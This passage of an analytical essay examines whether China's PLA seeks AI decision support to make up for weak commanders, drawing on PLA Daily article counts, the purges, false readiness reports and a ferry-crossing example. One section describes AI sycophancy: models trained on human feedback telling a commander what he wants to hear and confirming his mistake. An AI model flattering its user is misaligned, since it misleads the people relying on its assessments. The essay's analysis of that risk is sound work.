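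Timing is less helpful. The slogan spread in 2015 and AlphaGo won in 2016, so a surge of interest in 2016 would fit either explanation.

The compensation argument explains the PLA's priorities in 2017 better than imitation of the United States does, because the two militaries' priorities differed. Kania observed that the US military was concentrating on tactical uses with immediate benefits, such as Project Maven, which applied AI to drone video. The PLA was more interested in command decisions, war games and training. Weak commanders would explain that preference, but so would AlphaGo, which had suggested that machines could handle strategy. The two militaries' priorities have also grown closer. Li and Ji open their article with a US Air Force experiment in which AI proposes actions to commanders.

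Both explanations can be true, and they partly describe the same problem, because whether an officer can reach a decision depends on how long he has. An officer who could decide in three hours may fail to do so in ten minutes, so some otherwise adequate commanders become incapable in a faster war.

The two motives should still lead to different software. If speed matters most, the PLA should first put AI where seconds count, as in air defence and artillery, and in the elite units that would face the Americans. If it wants to make up for weak commanders, it should give the software to ordinary brigades and battalions, and the programs should explain their advice and help even when there is plenty of time. The commander at the bridge has from three o'clock until dawn to choose the ford, so speed would be a poor reason to give him the software. In its procurement requests, the PLA asks for faster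 decisions without showing whose decisions are too slow, or why. Trials that compared strong and weak officers, with and without the software, would reveal more about its motive, especially if the PLA then sent the software to the units whose commanders had gained the most.

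## Whether AI could make up for weak commanders

Even if the PLA wants AI partly because some of its commanders are weak, it may refuse to let software make decisions for them, and the software may give them bad advice. PLA Daily has published many articles on who should have authority, and they nearly always reserve the final decision for a human. There is much less evidence on whether the advice would be good.

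### Who decides, and why

Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, ran a keyword search of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and found about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. Lim then counted the articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

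Most of that rise reflects the paper's growing interest in AI. The number of articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems grew from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the number linking AI to command roughly tripled. Assertions of human authority grew only slightly faster, 3.4-fold, so the paper's position seems to have held steady rather than become more urgent. Lim also finds that position in the earliest years of the AI boom, so it is unlikely to be a recent hedge.

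The method counts phrases but does not measure how much emphasis an article gives them. An article about an American drone programme might use "human-in-the-loop" without recommending anything to the PLA. And because PLA Daily publishes nothing without official approval, the counts show what the institution is willing to repeat, which may differ from what its officers believe.

In a 2025 article that Lim cites, the main reason for keeping a human in command is that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. A commander who loses a brigade can lose his post or go to prison, but nobody can punish a program, so the argument would hold even if the program were better at commanding.

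PLA Daily has also argued that AI lacks certain abilities, an argument that progress in AI can overturn. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, the newspaper wrote on 31 December 2024 that AI works within preset boundaries and often lacks originality. But Kania noted in 2017 that PLA commentators had admired AlphaGo for inventing tactics that surprised human players, and that they wanted to use that ability in training.

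The newest statement, *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), appeared in PLA Daily on 3 December. It credits algorithms with fast calculation, pattern recognition and processing huge amounts of information. It argues that human wisdom lies in understanding complex situations, seeing into the nature of war, making value judgements and bearing ultimate responsibility. This is awkward for an army with weak commanders, because understanding a complex situation is very close to the first of the Five Incapables, the PLA's own list of what some of its commanders cannot do.

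PLA Daily writers have disagreed about whether AI could surpass human commanders. Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese colonel whose count of the newspaper's articles from 2023 was published by NDU Press, found that some writers expected humans to remain supreme on the battlefield for the foreseeable future. But *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) also describes a three-phase forecast from the newspaper. Commanders would first ask a language model about similar battles in history. The model would later write whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and eventually AI would dominate battlefield decisions. The forecast gave AI a good chance of surpassing most commanders, citing its high scores in the American bar exam and a biology olympiad. Those scores were weak evidence, since commanders have to make decisions with missing information and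 against an enemy trying to deceive them, which exams do not test. The idea also has support in the PLA's journals, as shown by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian's call in August 2026 for AI to automate decisions in real time, which InternetUA reported.

Diplomacy has done little to define the human role in military AI decisions. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the outcome on American television, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke only of launching a "major military operation". Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. A November 2024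 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden was narrower and clearer, stating that human beings, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Being "involved" requires less, because an officer who approves a plan he does not understand is still involved in the decision.

### Advice without authority

Lim uses PLA Daily's position to challenge a March 2026 Foreign Affairs essay by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul. They suggested, based on the PLA's procurement requests, that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI decision support to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim calls this the substitution thesis and finds almost no support for it in the newspaper.

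But decision support can compensate for a weak commander without replacing him. Suppose the brigade commander at the ruined bridge has a program that detects the tanks massing, ranks the ford as the best option and works out the order of march. He reads and approves the recommendation. By PLA Daily's standard he has made the decision and is responsible for it, although nearly all the skill came from the software. Lim's counts are good evidence that the PLA rejects giving machines formal authority, but they provide little evidence about whether it would let machines supply the competence.

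The PLA's choice of words allows for the possibility that AI could make up for weak commanders. In July 2026, a PLA Daily report, *"数智参谋"的算法升级了*, described a military engineer upgrading the algorithms of a "digital-intelligence staff officer". A staff officer has no command authority, but the 2015 complaint was that some commanders could not cope without their staff, so an artificial staff officer would be an obvious remedy.

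The December 2024 article is harder to reconcile with the argument that AI could make up for weak commanders, because it recommended a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". Under that model, AI would only execute a poor plan faster. But The Star reports that the article also called for machines to analyse data and suggest actions, with the final choice left to the commander. Only this second arrangement would help the officer at the bridge.

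Lim's larger point is that the purges have left many key posts without permanent holders. The Party removed Miao Hua, who had run the military's political work, in October 2025, and the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli followed in January 2026. In August 2026 the post of chief of the Joint Staff Department was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution, and full generals led only two of the theatre commands. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key posts were permanently filled.

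Lim sees a contradiction in an army that calls experienced commanders irreplaceable while its leader removes them. The contradiction is sharpest at the top, where the removed commanders set strategy and ran joint operations. Software that helps a brigade cross a river would not replace them. The shortage may also be temporary. Lim reports the analyst Joel Wuthnow's view that better-credentialed commanders will arrive in the late 2020s, though they will have less standing to resist Xi if he is too optimistic about a war.

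### Skills, meddling and missing data

Kania had doubts from the start about whether AI could make up for weak commanders. AI-enabled systems may in many cases need more highly trained people to run them. This problem is worst for the officers who most need help, since someone who cannot judge a situation may also be unable to tell when a program's assessment of it is wrong.

She also warned that AI could worsen the PLA's habits of micromanagement and mistrust. The better the picture on a superior's screen, the easier it is to skip echelons and command lower units directly. In a later PLA Daily article, *辩证看待精确指挥*, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao (2026) also cautioned that technology-aided "precise command" can turn into excessive intervention, which traps a commander in local detail and suppresses his subordinates' initiative.

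Their solution is for superiors to control a unit more or less closely depending on the mission, the complexity of the battlefield and the ability of the officers below. That is sensible for a single battle, but over several years it could keep weak officers weak, because the least able would get the closest supervision and the least practice in making decisions. In October 2026 another PLA Daily article, *善于向"柔性指挥"要战斗力*, called for "dynamic authorisation", which presumably means widening or narrowing a subordinate's powers as the fight changes. It kept centralised, unified command as the precondition.

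Zhu and Cai also told commanders not to wait for complete information, since a flood of data can create a new kind of fog. A November article, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), argued that AI has embedded uncertainty in every link of the chain of command, in less visible forms. For example, a commander with three conflicting reports of where tanks are knows that he is unsure. If a program merges the reports into one symbol on a map, he may not see that they conflicted, even if the symbol is in the wrong place.

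Kania's last major doubt was about data. Machine learning often needs enormous amounts of it, and PLA researchers had written that suitable operational data were scarce. Compiling a complete record of one's own forces is difficult, and enemies keep their data secret.

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) found the same complaint in a study of 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. A third of the articles were by authors from the PLA or its academies. Several authors worried that China had no recent combat data to train on and that its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of combat. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others said the military tracked its data poorly and had difficulty sharing it between services. Many did not trust AI systems whose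 reasoning they could not inspect.

Some of these articles are now out of date. They describe an AI that struggles with abstract concepts and cannot reason on its own, which is no longer a fair description. Modern models can also learn a good deal about war from foreign campaigns and general text, so they depend less on a large Chinese archive. But a better model still lacks evidence of how a particular PLA brigade performs under fire if nobody has ever seen it fight. The remedies the articles proposed included simulation, methods that learn from small samples, and help from commercial firms. Simulation can produce any number of battles, but each one contains its designers' assumptions about how the brigade would behave.

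### How a false report becomes bad advice

Some of the data the PLA does have may be false. Lim argues that the purges frighten officers into reporting what their superiors want to hear, and that these reports then enter the systems meant to correct human misjudgement, which make the false information seem certain.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer battalion has 20 ferry vehicles, but only nine work. Its commander has seen superiors disappear in the purges and does not want to attract attention, so he reports that 18 work. The group army must get 162 vehicles across a river before enemy reserves arrive in four hours. Each ferry carries one vehicle at a time and makes three trips an hour. A planning program calculates that 18 ferries will move 54 vehicles an hour and finish in three hours, while a detour over an intact road bridge would take three and a half, so it recommends the ferries.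 With only nine ferries, the crossing needs six hours, and a third of the force has not crossed when the enemy arrives.

The program's arithmetic was correct, and with the true figure it would have chosen the road bridge. Such errors can also affect later models. If the battalion had rehearsed the crossing in an exercise and recorded a time of three hours, that record could become training data, and a model trained on it would predict that such a battalion works twice as fast as it does.

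Lim points out that systems that work mainly from sensors are less exposed to inaccurate reports. A program that finds tanks in drone video or tracks submarines by sound does not rely mainly on readiness reports. But an enemy can deceive such systems, and the experts in Bresnick's study worried about camouflage and false targets. Sensors could also check some of the army's own claims. Several of those experts wanted to use equipment data to diagnose faults, and engine records would quickly show that 11 ferries had not moved for a month.

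False reporting weakens the argument that AI could make up for weak commanders in planning deployments, where that argument seemed strongest. Software is well suited to the calculations behind a deployment, but they start from what units report about their vehicles, fuel and ammunition. Judging what the enemy is doing relies more on cameras and radar, so an army with false internal reports could still get good warnings about enemy tanks while sending its own to the wrong places.

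It is uncertain how much the purges have added to the lying. New disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership evidently thinks both occur. Lim found the term for data fabrication (数据造假) six times in PLA Daily in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. A campaign against fabrication would raise that count even if officers were lying no more than before. The PLA press was also complaining about staged "problem shows" in 2015, long before the latest purges. Lim's account of the motive is plausible, but it rests on inference and other analysts' predictions.

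PLA Daily often discusses bad data, but only as a technical fault. Lim counted about 340 articles linking AI to training data or data quality. One warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. None connected the pressure to misreport created by the purges with the data military AI would depend on. Lim acknowledges that the newspaper may be unable to print this, since it would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. PLA engineers may well discuss the problem in private, but they cannot use the army's main newspaper to warn the officers who fill in the forms.

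### Software that agrees with its user

A language model can mislead a commander even when every report is honest. In June 2026, PLA Daily warned of AI sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is plainly wrong. Liu reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper called this a "severe threat" and blamed the way developers train models, including their use of human feedback. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer agreement, training makes the model more likely to agree.

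If the commander at the bridge has decided that the tanks are retreating and asks a sycophantic model to confirm it, the model will emphasize the two vehicles driving away and play down the thirty that are not, leaving him confident in his mistake. An able officer is more likely to ask what would prove him wrong, so sycophancy does the most harm to the weak commanders the software is supposed to help.

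The opposite error, automation bias, means accepting a program's output because a program produced it. It is among the concerns in Bresnick's study. Designers can reduce both errors, for example by having the software give its assessment before the commander states his own and by making it show the evidence against the plan it recommends. A hesitant commander might not welcome the second feature, because it gives him another reason to wait.

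### An imperfect tool against a poor commander

Despite these faults, the PLA may still be better off with the software. A planning program only has to improve on what the officer in the post would have done without it, even if it can't match a great general. That is easier when the officer would otherwise have driven on to a ruined bridge.

The false readiness report is a good test of this reply. A staff officer working without AI would have read the same figure of 18 ferries and also calculated three hours. Bad data hurt an army with or without AI, but the software could make the harm worse if a neat display discourages someone from telephoning the battalion, or if the staff officer who knew about the broken ferries is no longer involved in planning. It could also reduce the harm by comparing the claim with fuel and maintenance records faster than any person could.

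There is little direct evidence that AI could make up for weak commanders. Kania wrote that AI "could compensate" for problems of talent and training, but that was a judgement about the future. The best-known Chinese result, CASIA-Prophet's seven-to-one win over human teams in 2017, shows that a program could outplay skilled people in a war game. But the program played in place of people rather than helping them, and a war game gives players accurate information about their own forces. The result does not show how well a mediocre officer would do with help from such a program, using reports that may be false. According to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026), Xi asked the PLA in July 2026 for rigorous, combat-oriented testing. Such tests could provide evidence if the units taking part reported the results honestly.

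Some PLA writers expect the obstacles to disappear. Takagi found one argument in PLA Daily that compares today's difficulties with AI to the horse manure that piled up in London's streets in the early twentieth century. That problem seemed insoluble until cars replaced horses, and according to the argument, new forms of war might make the difficulties with AI just as irrelevant. Takagi responds that air-power theorists of the 1920s believed bombing alone could force a country to surrender, and the Second World War proved them wrong.

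An AI tool that improves the average decision could still make the worst outcomes worse. Fifty mediocre commanders working independently will make different mistakes, and some will be lucky. If all fifty rely on the same program, and it was trained on false exercise records, they may all make the same mistake at once.
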